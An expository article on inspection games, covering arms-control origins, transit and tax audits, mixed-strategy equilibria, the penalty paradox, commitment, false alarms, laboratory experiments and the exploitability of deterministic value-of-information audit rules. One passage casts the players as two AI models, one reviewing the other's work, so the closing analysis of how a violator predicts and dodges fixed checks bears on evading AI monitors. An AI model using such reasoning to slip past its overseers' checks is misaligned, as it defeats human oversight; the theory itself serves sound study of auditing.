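# Inspection games, randomized auditing and how predictable attention is exploited

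## Inspectors, violators and the value of information

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party checks whether a second party is following a rule it might gain by breaking. For example, a tax office audits returns, a transit company checks tickets, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits nuclear plants to confirm that no material has gone into weapons. Inspectors can never check everything, a limit that Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) treat as typical in *Inspection Games over Time*. They therefore have to choose where and when to look, and the other side can plan around that choice.

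The inspector is the party that decides what to check, whether it is an agency, a single reviewer or a computer program. The party under inspection is called the violator even if it complies, since it may follow or break the rule, depending on which benefits it more. Arms-control officials have often disliked this model because it treats a state that has ratified a treaty as a possible cheat. Avenhaus (2004) replies in *Applications of Inspection Games* that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain or lose by breaking the treaty. The audit budget is the number of checks the inspector can make, and the audit probability is the chance that a given item, place or period is checked.

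Many inspections are not games. A factory that samples its own light bulbs is looking for faults that nobody planned, and a worn machine produces them regardless of when the factory samples. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish such quality control from inspection games for this reason, though they admit the boundary is not sharp. Some engineers, for example, schedule equipment checks as if failures would come at the worst possible moment, which treats nature as an opponent.

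### Origins in arms control

Serious work began in the early 1960s, when, according to Avenhaus, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of treaty inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger judge that the first genuine inspection game in the open literature was probably the one in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher's 1962 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Dresher's inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons parts coming off an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic tremors under a ban on nuclear tests, any of which could be an explosion. Dresher assumed that the other side might tamper with the batch to make detection less likely, whereas textbook sampling takes the batch as given. He derived the best sampling procedure from the number of inspections and the number of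 events.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain, and let the inspector announce the inspection probabilities in advance. The inspected player can't make a similar announcement, because it has already promised to comply and can hardly threaten in public to break its word.

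The problems theorists studied next changed with the treaties of the day. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, distinguish an early phase, from about 1961 to 1968, in which theorists worked on a test ban and paid little attention to measurement error. After 1968, they had to deal with it because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Inspectors under the treaty compare a plant's books with its measured stock, and a gap may come from theft or from an imprecise instrument, so the models had to include statistics and account for false alarms. From 1985, newer agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons posed harder problems, as did the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

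By then the models had also spread to civilian life. The standard survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), covers auditing and accounting, including insurance, and environmental surveillance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) adds tax audits, fare evasion and homeland security. Theorists have studied customs patrols against smugglers for decades, but Avenhaus and Krieger found no real application of that work in the open literature. They suspect that some applications exist but remain confidential.

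### The terms of the game

In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors on the city's trains and buses. Avenhaus treated the complaint as a textbook case. A lone inspector would collect many fines because many passengers would ride without paying. If the company checked everyone, everyone would pay, and a large, expensive staff would collect no fines.

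A player's **best reply** is the action with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does. Suppose a train ticket costs 3 euros and the fine for riding without one is 60 euros. If the company checks one passenger in a hundred, riding without a ticket costs an average of 60 cents in fines, so the passenger's best reply is to ride without one. If it checks one in ten, the average rises to 6 euros, and the best reply is to buy a ticket.

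Checking one passenger in ten by lot is a **mixed strategy**, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Always checking, or never checking, is a pure strategy. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that both players can work out the probabilities and that only the outcome of the draw stays hidden until the moment of play. A passenger may know that the odds are one in ten, as long as nothing reveals whether today's bus will be checked. This secrecy apparently failed in Munich, where Avenhaus suspects that the inspections lost money partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start work, so the checks were no longer random for the people the inspectors most needed to catch.

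An **equilibrium** is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The ticket game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the company always checks, passengers pay, so the company would save money by not checking. If it never checks, passengers ride free, so a check would earn a fine. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize among their actions. In the ticket game's equilibrium, the company checks each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which is one in twenty.

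In a **zero-sum game**, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose one customs boat guards a strait with two channels against one smuggler. If a load gets through, the smuggler gains 1 and customs lose 1, and if it is seized, both get 0. If customs choose the channel by tossing a coin, the load gets through half the time whatever the smuggler does. If they guard the northern channel seven nights in ten, a smuggler who has noticed goes south and gets through seven times in ten. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so an inspector who has found one doesn't need to search for a better one. The ticket game is not zero-sum, because the company pays the ticket inspectors' wages and the passenger gains nothing from them. Nuclear safeguards are not zero-sum either once false alarms are possible, since a false alarm hurts both sides.

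**Commitment**, also called inspector leadership, means announcing a checking rule in advance and being unable to back out of it. If the transit company publicly binds itself to checking one passenger in fifteen, riding free costs 4 euros on average against a fare of 3, so passengers who compare the two pay. The rule must be binding because once everyone pays, each further check costs wages and earns no fines. A company that was free to stop checking would be tempted to, and passengers could foresee that. Commitment can also help the inspector without any increase in checking. In von Stengel's game, which runs over many periods, the committed inspector uses the same probabilities as an uncommitted one, but the violator complies for as long as any inspections remain instead of mixing between compliance and violation. This leaves the inspector better off.

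### What one check is worth

Decision analysis, the study of a single decision maker's choices under uncertainty, offers a different way to decide what to check, without assuming an opponent. The **value of information** is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision maker learns something first. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work for the simplest version, the expected gain in money.

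An inspector must release or discard an output that is faulty with probability 0.1. Releasing a faulty output costs 100, releasing a sound one costs nothing, and discarding any output costs 20. Without a check, the inspector should release the output, because the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 20 for discarding it. If a check reveals for certain whether the output is faulty, the inspector can discard it only when it is faulty, which lowers the expected cost to 0.1 × 20 = 2. The inspector should therefore pay at most 10 − 2 = 8 for the check.

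The same sum works for any fault probability *p*. Without a check the inspector pays the smaller of 100*p* and 20; with one, 20*p*. The difference is the value of the check:

value = min(100*p*, 20) − 20*p*

At *p* = 0.01 the check is worth only 0.8, because the output is almost certainly fine and checking would rarely change the decision. The value peaks at 16 when *p* = 0.2, where releasing and discarding look equally good, and falls to 2 at *p* = 0.9, where the inspector would discard the output anyway. A less reliable check is worth less. At *p* = 0.1, one that catches only 80 percent of faults and never condemns a sound output reduces the expected cost to 3.6, so it is worth 6.4.

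With many outputs and a small audit budget, it is natural to rank the outputs by the value of the information each check would provide, then check from the top. This ranking compares values across separate decisions, so it can depend on how value is measured. Analysts who allow for risk aversion have used several measures, including the gain in expected utility and the highest price worth paying for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that these two measures are guaranteed to give the same ranking only if the decision maker is risk neutral.

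The paper's example is a firm with two departments. The first can take or refuse a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $2,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $2,000. If the firm is risk-neutral, knowing the result beforehand is worth $500 to the first department and $300 to the second, whether measured by expected utility or by price. Over a certain range of risk aversion, the first department's information is worth more by expected utility, but the second's is worth more by price. Using expected cost, as with the faulty output, avoids this conflict.

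### Where the 0.1 comes from

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the fault probability as fixed, whether or not anyone checks. The inspector may have estimated it at 0.1 after finding a hundred bad outputs among a thousand past ones. Treating it as fixed is reasonable for the worn machine. Suppose instead that the faults come from a supplier who saves money by skipping a step, and that a check costs 9. Since a check is worth only 8, the inspector never checks and releases everything, expecting to lose 10 on each output. The supplier notices and starts skipping the step half the time. The inspector's arithmetic was correct for a fault probability of 0.1, but the decision not to check has raised that probability to 0.5, and the expected loss is now 50 per output.

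Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, named the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the man alone on an island. Someone without an umbrella who stays at home because rain is likely faces a problem for decision theory. A driver in a hurry who wonders whether the police are patrolling is playing a game against a rational opponent, so the chance of meeting a patrol can depend on how the police expect drivers to behave. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, found that many firms use decision theory to set up their fraud-detection software, as though fraudsters would not respond to the settings.

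In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) found that firms usually incur lower costs when they configure software for detecting network intruders with game theory rather than decision theory, which often leads them to make the system too strict or too lax. Where the two methods recommend nearly the same settings, decision theory does as well or better. Decision theory is also easier to apply because it requires an estimate of how often attacks happen, which a firm can get fairly easily, whereas game theory requires the attackers' gains and losses.

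*Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* defends decision analysis against Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, arguing that in many environments its standard tools handle strategic opponents as well as game theory does, and presents equivalence results for those cases. This must be possible in principle, since an inspector could assign a separate fault probability to each checking rule under consideration. But a single figure from past records can't supply those probabilities. To estimate them, the inspector has to predict how the violator will respond to each rule, which is the same problem game theory addresses.

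The inspector must therefore choose between a number that is easy to estimate but may change as soon as anyone acts on it, and payoffs that are more stable but hard to observe. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that analysts can often estimate a violator's payoffs only very roughly, or not at all. But in several of the games they solve, the inspector's equilibrium probabilities do not depend on those payoffs, which makes the second option more practical.

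## One inspector and one possible violator

The smallest inspection game has one inspector, one possible violator and a single item. The inspector chooses whether to check the item, and the violator chooses whether to comply, without either seeing the other's choice first. The players could be a tax office and a taxpayer, or two AI models, one of which reviews the other's work. Suppose the violator gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 if caught. The inspector loses 2 by checking and 20 if it misses a violation, but a violation found in time does it no harm.

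| | Violator complies | Violator violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | inspector −2, violator 0 | inspector −2, violator −40 |
| **Inspector does not check** | inspector 0, violator 0 | inspector −20, violator +10 |

### Why neither player can settle on one choice

As in the ticket game, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the table one player would do better by switching. If the inspector always checks, the violator complies, and the inspector could then save 2 by not checking. If the inspector stops checking, the violator gains 10 by violating, and the inspector again has reason to spend 2 on a check that prevents 20 of harm. Tsebelis described this cycle for police and speeding drivers. The exact numbers matter little, as long as a check costs less than the harm it prevents. If a check cost 25, the inspector would never check, the violator would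 always violate, and neither would have a reason to change.

The equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies. A player who strictly preferred one action would take it every time, so each player randomizes only if the other's behaviour makes both actions equally good. Let *q* be the audit probability. The violator is indifferent when violating pays the same as complying, which is 0:

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 0, so *q* = 10/50 = 0.2

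For any gain *G* and any loss *L*, the same step gives the **deterrence threshold**, *q* = *G*/(*G* + *L*). The possible violator does better to violate if the probability of inspection is below this threshold and to comply if it is above.

Now let *p* be the probability of a violation. The inspector is indifferent when the certain cost of a check equals the expected harm from not checking:

2 = 20*p*, so *p* = 0.1

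In general, *p* is the cost of a check divided by the harm from a missed violation. The inspector's expected cost in equilibrium is 2, with 0.4 from checks (0.2 × 2) and 1.6 from missed violations (0.1 × 0.8 × 20). The violator's expected payoff is 0, the same as from complying.

The audit probability depends only on the violator's payoffs, and the violation probability depends only on the inspector's. An inspector who works from the value of information therefore can't find the right audit rate without also knowing what the violator stands to gain and lose. At *p* = 0.1, a check prevents 2 of expected harm and costs 2, so the value of information favors neither checking nor refraining.

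Few drivers decide at random whether to speed, and the equilibrium does not require them to. Tsebelis describes a version in which payoffs vary among officers and among drivers, and each person knows only their own. Everyone chooses the action with the best expected payoff, and as uncertainty about others' payoffs shrinks, the proportions who speed and who enforce approach the equilibrium probabilities. On this reading, *p* = 0.1 means that one driver in ten speeds.

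### The penalty paradox

Suppose a legislature doubles the violator's loss to 80. The deterrence threshold falls to 10/90, or about 0.11, so the inspector checks little more than half as often. The violation probability stays at 0.1 because neither the cost of a check nor the harm from a missed violation has changed. Tsebelis proved that a harsher penalty reduces enforcement and leaves the violation rate unchanged in the equilibrium of every two-by-two game with the same cycle of best replies, a result known as the penalty paradox.

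Tsebelis accepts that a harsher penalty may well reduce violations at first. The police then notice that they are catching fewer people and cut their patrols, and violations climb back. The inspector ends up no better off. In the example, spending on checks falls from 0.4 to about 0.22, but expected harm from missed violations rises from 1.6 to about 1.78, so the total is still 2.

Rewarding compliance does not reduce violations either. Tsebelis shows that welfare policies meant to make crime less attractive leave the equilibrium violation rate unchanged and lead the police to enforce less. Reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs instead. If a check cost 1 rather than 2, or if the inspector were held responsible for twice the harm, the violation rate would fall to 0.05.

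The paradox also depends on the inspector not profiting from the penalty. A transit company keeps its fines, so a higher fine increases the company's gain from each catch as well as the passenger's loss. If the inspector in the example collected the violator's loss of 40, the violation probability would be 2/(20 + 40), or about 0.03, and doubling the loss would lower it to 0.02. Theory therefore does not always predict that fines fail. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied an inspection game in which the standard analysis predicts that fines deter violations, and found that they did in an experiment.

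### Announcing the rate in advance

The inspector can lower its expected cost by committing to a rate before the violator chooses. At an announced rate of 0.21, violating brings the violator 10 × 0.79 − 40 × 0.21 = −0.5, so the violator complies. The inspector then pays only for checks, at an expected cost of 0.42 instead of 2. As the rate falls toward 0.2, the cost approaches 0.4. The inspector checks slightly more often than it would without commitment, so the whole saving comes from preventing violations.

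A larger penalty now helps. If a caught violator loses 80, an inspection rate just above 0.11 secures compliance at a cost of about 0.22. If the budget fixes the rate at 0.15, a loss of 40 fails to deter but a loss of 80 succeeds. Penalties work the same way in the economic approach to crime, which is usually traced to Gary Becker's 1968 article and which Tsebelis set out to refute. Becker's approach takes the chance of getting caught as given, and it is given when the inspector is bound to a fixed rate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the inspector can commit.

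Tsebelis denied that moving first would change the result. He argued that if the police choose a rate above the threshold, the public stops speeding, the police then want to patrol less, and only the old rate can last. But this assumes the police can revise the rate after the public has responded, which commitment rules out. In Maschler's and von Stengel's models, the inspector cannot make that revision, and the violator complies.

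In practice, an inspector should announce a rate well above the estimated threshold, because setting the rate too low costs far more than setting it too high. If the violator's gain is 12 rather than the estimated 10, the threshold is about 0.23. At a rate of 0.21, the violator violates every time and the inspector's expected cost rises to about 16. A rate of 0.3 costs only 0.6 and deters any violator whose gain is below about 17.

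A committed inspector may also prefer not to deter violations. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, showed that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase violations. In the example, this could happen if the inspector earned a bonus of 100 for every violation caught. An inspection rate just above 0.2 deters everyone, earns no bonuses and costs 0.4. At a rate just below 0.2, the violator always violates, and the inspector expects about 20 in bonuses, against 16 in harm and 0.4 in checks, so the inspector does better by letting the violations continue.

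### What makes an announcement credible

An inspector whose announcement deters violations is tempted to stop checking, like the transit company whose passengers all pay. The possible violator therefore needs some reason to believe that the checks will continue.

Outsiders have better grounds for believing an inspector if they can see the checks themselves. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and observes only how many offenders the agent catches. A low count could result from many checks on a law-abiding population or a few checks on a lawless one. Where several levels of monitoring would produce the same count, the authority can get the agent to carry out only the lowest. Raising the punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can bring about. An inspector who publishes the number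 of checks and lets a third party verify the random draw is therefore easier to believe than one who publishes only arrests. An inspector with many targets could publish its full list of audit probabilities in the same way.

Publicity about convictions can support an announcement for a while. Dilme and Garrett (2017) start from the finding that publicized law enforcement successes temporarily reduce offending, an effect they call residual deterrence. Their model adds to the basic game the costs of starting enforcement, such as hiring specialists and coordinating staff.

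### Missed violations and false alarms

The example so far assumes that a check always finds a violation if there is one. If a check finds a violation only half the time, the violator's chance of getting caught is *q*/2, and the inspection rate needed for deterrence doubles to 0.4. Commitment then costs the inspector about 0.8. Without commitment, the inspector's expected cost rises from 2 to 4, because a check now prevents only half the expected harm and the violation probability has to reach 0.2 before a check is worth its cost of 2. If a check found fewer than one violation in five, even checking every item would not deter the violator.

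Many inspections also raise false alarms. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which the inspector must decide whether the other side has broken the rule, using noisy data that the other side may have manipulated. If the inspector makes the test more sensitive, it will also accuse more parties who complied.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, worked out what this means for commitment. Their inspector announces beforehand which measurements will trigger an alarm at each of several dates. The violator then decides whether to divert material and, if so, how much to take at each date. A false alarm costs both sides something, though less than a real detection. Write α for the probability of a false alarm, β for the probability that a violation escapes detection, and *F* for what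 a false alarm costs the violator. Complying is at least as good as violating when

*F*α ≤ *L*(1 − β) − *G*β

The left side is the expected loss from complying and the right side is the expected loss from violating, and the two are equal in equilibrium. The inspector accepts just enough false alarms to secure compliance. Among tests with that false-alarm probability, the inspector picks the one that performs best against the diversion pattern that is hardest to detect.

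False alarms raise the inspector's cost of commitment in two ways. They make compliance less attractive to the violator, so the inspector must check more often, and each false alarm also costs the inspector directly. Suppose a check finds 50 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of compliant items, and each false alarm costs the violator 20 and the inspector 10. The false alarms raise the inspection rate needed for compliance from 0.4 to about 0.43, and the inspector's expected cost from 0.8 to about 1.3. A more sensitive setting might find 90 percent of violations but flag 40 percent of compliant items. The required rate would fall to about 0.27, but the extra false alarms would raise the expected cost to about 1.6. In this case, the inspector does better to use the less sensitive setting and check more often.

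Another difficulty is that if the commitment succeeds, the violator complies and every alarm is false. The inspector can infer this but must still respond to each alarm as the announced rule requires, because a violator who expected alarms to be dismissed would no longer have a reason to comply. Avenhaus and Okada avoid the problem by assuming that neither side can change its decision once the game has started. They note that inspectors in various international safeguards systems notify the other side of their procedures.

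The two error probabilities are enough for the inspector only if the time of detection doesn't matter. In that case the inspector can wait until the last date, when the evidence is fullest, to decide whether to raise an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada show that when early detection is worth more, the inspector can, under certain assumptions, judge a test by its average run lengths, which are the average times it takes to raise an alarm when the other side complies and when it violates.

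### Laboratory tests of the paradox

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the penalty paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal and half could inspect, and everyone kept the same role for 30 rounds. Each round had new groups of two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, each assigned to one of them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on an inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions started with the low punishment and others with the high one.

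In equilibrium, people would steal half the time under both punishments, while the inspection rate would fall from 83 percent to 20 percent as the punishment rose. The observed rates of stealing and inspection both fell. The table shows the range containing the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| Order of punishments | Punishment | Thefts | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low first | 6 | 54–66% | 48–56% |
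| Low first | 25 | 33–46% | 31–40% |
| High first | 6 | 64–72% | 54–64% |
| High first | 25 | 44–52% | 42–56% |
| Equilibrium | 6 | 50% | 83% |
| Equilibrium | 25 | 50% | 20% |

The inspectors inspected less often when the punishment was higher, as predicted, but the drop was much too small. They inspected too rarely under the low punishment to make theft unprofitable, and so often under the high one that a thief could expect to lose points. The thieves therefore had good reason to respond to the punishment. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), which appears to draw on the same 196 subjects, adds that people learned only slowly in this setting.

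Rauhut and Junker attribute the result to bounded rationality, the limits on how well people process information and make choices. They simulated players who responded to the average of their past encounters. Without randomness in their decisions, these players reproduced the equilibrium rates on average. When chance made up about half of each decision, the simulation came close to the human results. This fit is only suggestive because, as Rauhut and Junker acknowledge, the simulated results depend on the kind of randomness they chose.

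The game also predicts that paying inspectors more for catching thieves should reduce theft without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this on 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspections also rose. In each experiment, the side whose payoffs stayed the same changed its behaviour, as the theory predicts, but the side whose payoffs changed also behaved differently, contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

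*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) sets the game in a workplace. An employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect, and an employee caught shirking loses the wage. Given the payoffs, the equilibrium rates of shirking and inspection are both 75 percent. Employers inspected 70 percent of the time, but employees shirked only 46 percent of the time. At that level of shirking, an inspection cost the employer more in a single round than it saved.

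In other versions, the employer could give up a few points after an inspection to take three times as many from the employee, or to give the employee three times as many. A selfish employer would never do either, so neither option changes the one-shot equilibrium. Each option cut shirking to 29 percent. When employers could give rewards without inspecting first, shirking fell to 15 percent.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on the assumption that enforcers relax when penalties rise. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the sanction but not the chance of detection. Another member chose that chance from five levels between 25 and 85 percent. Higher sanctions went with more detection when a participant had chosen the sanction, but the two were unrelated when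 a computer had drawn it at random. Potential takers did not anticipate this pattern. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions, about a third expected less, and on average the detection they expected hardly changed with the sanction. Still, they took the money less often when the sanction was higher.

These results do not refute the equilibrium, because monitors paid for detection and earned nothing for catching anyone. A purely selfish monitor would have chosen the cheapest level of detection whatever the sanction. There is also little data on the highest sanction, since only four groups with a deliberately chosen sanction ended up with it. But the experiment suggests that people who enforce rules may treat a severe penalty as a sign that the offence matters, and so check more.

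### Repeated play and many players

The penalty paradox drew objections almost at once. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), Bianco and Ordeshook debated with Tsebelis whether a two-player, single-round game can represent a police force and a public that meet repeatedly. As Rauhut and Junker summarize the exchange, Bianco proposed that the two sides could strike a deal in which the violator complies as long as the inspector doesn't inspect. This would avoid both inspections and punishments. Harsher penalties would make the deal easier to sustain and so reduce crime after all. Tsebelis replied that such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police.

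Bianco's deal faces another obstacle, which Nosenzo and colleagues identify in their workplace game and which also applies to the example here. A violator who breaks the deal once gains 10 and can then comply forever for a payoff of 0, the same as before. Renewed checking does not hurt someone who complies from then on. The deal could hold if checks were a burden even for the compliant. Otherwise the inspector has to reward good behaviour. Nosenzo and colleagues show that the players can sustain an arrangement in which the employer never inspects and the employee shirks once every so many rounds. The shirking can be rare if the game is likely enough to continue. Repetition can therefore bring violations well below the one-shot equilibrium, though not to zero, and only if the inspector tolerates some of them.

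Tsebelis argued that the paradox also holds in large populations. If members of the public choose whichever of complying or violating has recently worked better for them, and the police choose between their own options in the same way, the population settles at the equilibrium rates without anyone reasoning strategically. Rauhut and Junker's simulations support this only in part. With a thousand potential thieves, a thousand inspectors and no randomness in their decisions, the rates averaged out at the equilibrium but swung widely around it. A legislature that raised penalties and measured crime soon afterwards could easily mistake a swing for a lasting effect.

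The result changes if the inspector looks further ahead than the violators do. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, modelled one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted would-be criminals. The forward-looking inspector earns as much as one who could commit to a probability of inspection. In a 2008 working paper of the same title, Andreozzi warned that such an inspector may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one, so an inspector can do well without keeping violations low.

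Ozdogan and Barlo (2021) are more hopeful about compliance, but only when violators are short-sighted. In their model, these violators are unsure whether the regulator is a type that behaves in a fixed way regardless of cost. A patient regulator can use this doubt to build a reputation that prevents bad behaviour in the long run at no cost. If the violator is also long-lived and patient enough, reputation no longer ensures near-permanent good behaviour.

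## Why checking the most valuable item first can be exploited

An inspector with a single item decides only whether to check it. With many items, the inspector also has to choose among them. Ranking them by the value of a check gives the value-of-information rule, which works as follows:

1. Give each item a probability of being bad, based on past records or a model.
2. Score each item by how much a check would reduce the expected loss.
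3. Check the items with the highest scores until the audit budget runs out.
4. Revise the probabilities in light of the results, and return to step 2.

The rule involves no chance, so anyone who knows the probabilities and the formula can work out the next check. This predictability does no harm when nobody is trying to avoid the checks, and the rule can even be optimal. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a searcher looking for a target in one of several boxes, who knows how likely each box is to hold the target, how long each box takes to search, and how often a search overlooks a target that is there. To find the target as quickly as possible on average, the searcher should divide each box's chance of success on the next look by the time the look takes, and open the box with the highest result. After a failed look, the searcher lowers the probability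 for that box and recalculates. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the target's position do not depend on the order of the search.

### Three items and one check

Suppose a violator corrupts exactly one of three items, and the inspector can check only one. Releasing the corrupted item causes harm of 10 if it is A, 6 if it is B and 3 if it is C. A check always detects corruption and prevents the harm, but the inspector must release the two unchecked items. The violator gains whatever the inspector loses, so the game is zero-sum. An item's score is the probability that it is corrupted times the harm from releasing it if it is.

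If the inspector thinks each item is equally likely to be bad, the scores are 3.33 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The inspector therefore checks A and expects to lose (0 + 6 + 3)/3 = 3. But a violator who knows the rule corrupts B, and the inspector loses 6.

The inspector can do better by drawing the item at random with the right probabilities. Say it checks A with probability *a* and B otherwise. Corrupting A then costs the inspector 10(1 − *a*) on average, and corrupting B costs 6*a*. Raising *a* protects A and exposes B, so the worst case is mildest where the two losses are equal:

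10(1 − *a*) = 6*a*, so *a* = 10/16 = 0.625

The inspector now loses 3.75 on average whether the violator corrupts A or B. The inspector never needs to check C, because corrupting C causes a loss of at most 3. The average loss of 3.75 is the value of the game, which *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes as the payoff an optimal player is guaranteed, on average, against any opponent.

The **exploitability** of a checking rule is how much more it loses than the best randomized rule when the violator plays a best reply to each. In a two-player zero-sum game, this matches the definition in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), which subtracts the opponent's equilibrium payoff from the opponent's best-reply payoff. Always checking A has an exploitability of 6 − 3.75 = 2.25.

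| Checking rule | Loss if A is bad | Loss if B is bad | Loss if C is bad | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Each item with probability 1/3 | 6.67 | 4 | 2 | 2.92 |
| In proportion to the scores | 4.74 | 4.11 | 2.53 | 0.99 |
| A with 0.625, B with 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |

Randomizing checks helps only if the probabilities are close to the right ones. Uniform random checking does worse than the predictable rule because it spends a third of the checks on C, which the violator has little reason to corrupt, and leaves A unchecked two times in three. Drawing items in proportion to their scores removes more than half of the exploitability but still wastes checks on C.

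### Why better beliefs do not repair the rule

Correcting the inspector's assumption that all three items are equally likely to be bad would not fix the rule. In equilibrium, the violator corrupts A with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.625, choosing the less harmful item more often because the inspector guards it less. An inspector who knows these probabilities will score A at 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 and B at 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. Because these scores are equal, the rule gives no reason to check A five times in eight.

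The violator's choice depends on how the inspector breaks the tie. If the inspector always chooses A, the violator corrupts B every time and the loss returns to 6. If the inspector tosses a coin, the violator corrupts A and the loss is 5. The violator has no reason to change only when the inspector checks A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375. As in the game with one item, the inspector has to find these probabilities by calculating what the violator would gain from each item.

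Values also equalize when checks cost money and the inspector can make any number of them. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), an attacker targets one facility or none, and a defender pays for each facility it protects. In equilibrium, no facility's probability of attack exceeds the level at which the expected benefit of protecting it equals the cost. The defender protects only facilities whose probability of attack is exactly at that level.

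The box search changes in the same way once someone hides the target on purpose. Lidbetter describes an equalizing strategy, in which the hider chooses each box with a probability proportional to its search time divided by its detection probability. Every box then gives the searcher the same chance of success per unit of time. Suppose there are ten boxes, each takes one minute to search, and a search never misses. If the hider knows that the searcher follows a fixed order, the hider uses the last box and the search takes ten minutes. If the searcher instead starts at a random box and continues in order, returning to the first box after the tenth, the search takes 5.5 minutes on average wherever the target is. Every search an optimal searcher might randomly select is a best reply to the hider's probabilities. A searcher who knew those probabilities and followed the ratio rule would therefore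 make no mistake on any single occasion, but could still repeat the same order until the hider learned it.

Equal scores at the start don't always mean the hider has found an equilibrium, though. Lidbetter gives an example with two boxes that each take one unit of time to search. A look finds the target half the time if it is in box 1 and 15 times in 16 if it is in box 2. Among the inspector's best replies to the equalizing strategy, even the one that finds a target in box 1 fastest takes 2.53 looks on average to do so, compared with 2.33 for box 2. The hider would therefore do better to use box 1 more often. When the inspector can return to the same item, the hider has to consider the whole sequence of looks.

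### Updating beliefs moves the gap

An inspector who keeps losing 6 on B will presumably notice. Suppose the game repeats, and the inspector learns after each round which item was bad. The inspector starts each item's count of bad cases at one and adds one each time that item is bad. An item's score is its count times its harm, which ranks the items in the same order as probability times harm, and the inspector checks the item with the highest score. The violator does the same calculation to predict which item will be checked, then corrupts the most harmful of the others. C is never corrupted, so its score stays at 3.

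| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Item checked | Item corrupted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | A | B | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | B | A | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | A | B | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | A | B | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | B | A | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 24 | A | B | 6 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 | A (tie) | B | 6 |
| 8 | 30 | 36 | B | A | 10 |

The inspector catches nothing in eight rounds and loses 60, or 7.5 per round. It would have lost only 6 per round by ignoring the evidence and always checking A. The same eight-round pattern then repeats for as long as the game lasts.

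This failure is hard to spot because the averages match the equilibrium. The inspector's beliefs approach the violator's equilibrium probabilities, 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B, and the inspector checks A in five rounds out of eight, its own equilibrium frequency. But the violator can predict each check and always targets the other item.

### The regret result

Computer scientists study this problem as online learning, in which a decision maker chooses repeatedly without knowing what comes next. They measure a rule by its **regret**, which is how much more the best single fixed choice, judged in hindsight, would have earned than the rule did. In the eight rounds above, always checking A would have lost 30, as would always checking B. The inspector lost 60, so the average regret is 30/8 = 3.75 per round.

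Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls the inspector's method Follow the Leader because it always picks the option with the best total so far. This method is optimal when each round is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution, as with faults from a worn machine whose condition doesn't change. It fails against an opponent, as does every other deterministic rule, because the opponent can work out the rule's next choice. In Hartline's proof, the opponent gives that choice a payoff of 0 and every other option a payoff of 1. The rule earns nothing, while some fixed option earns at least half the maximum, so regret is at least 1/2 per round.

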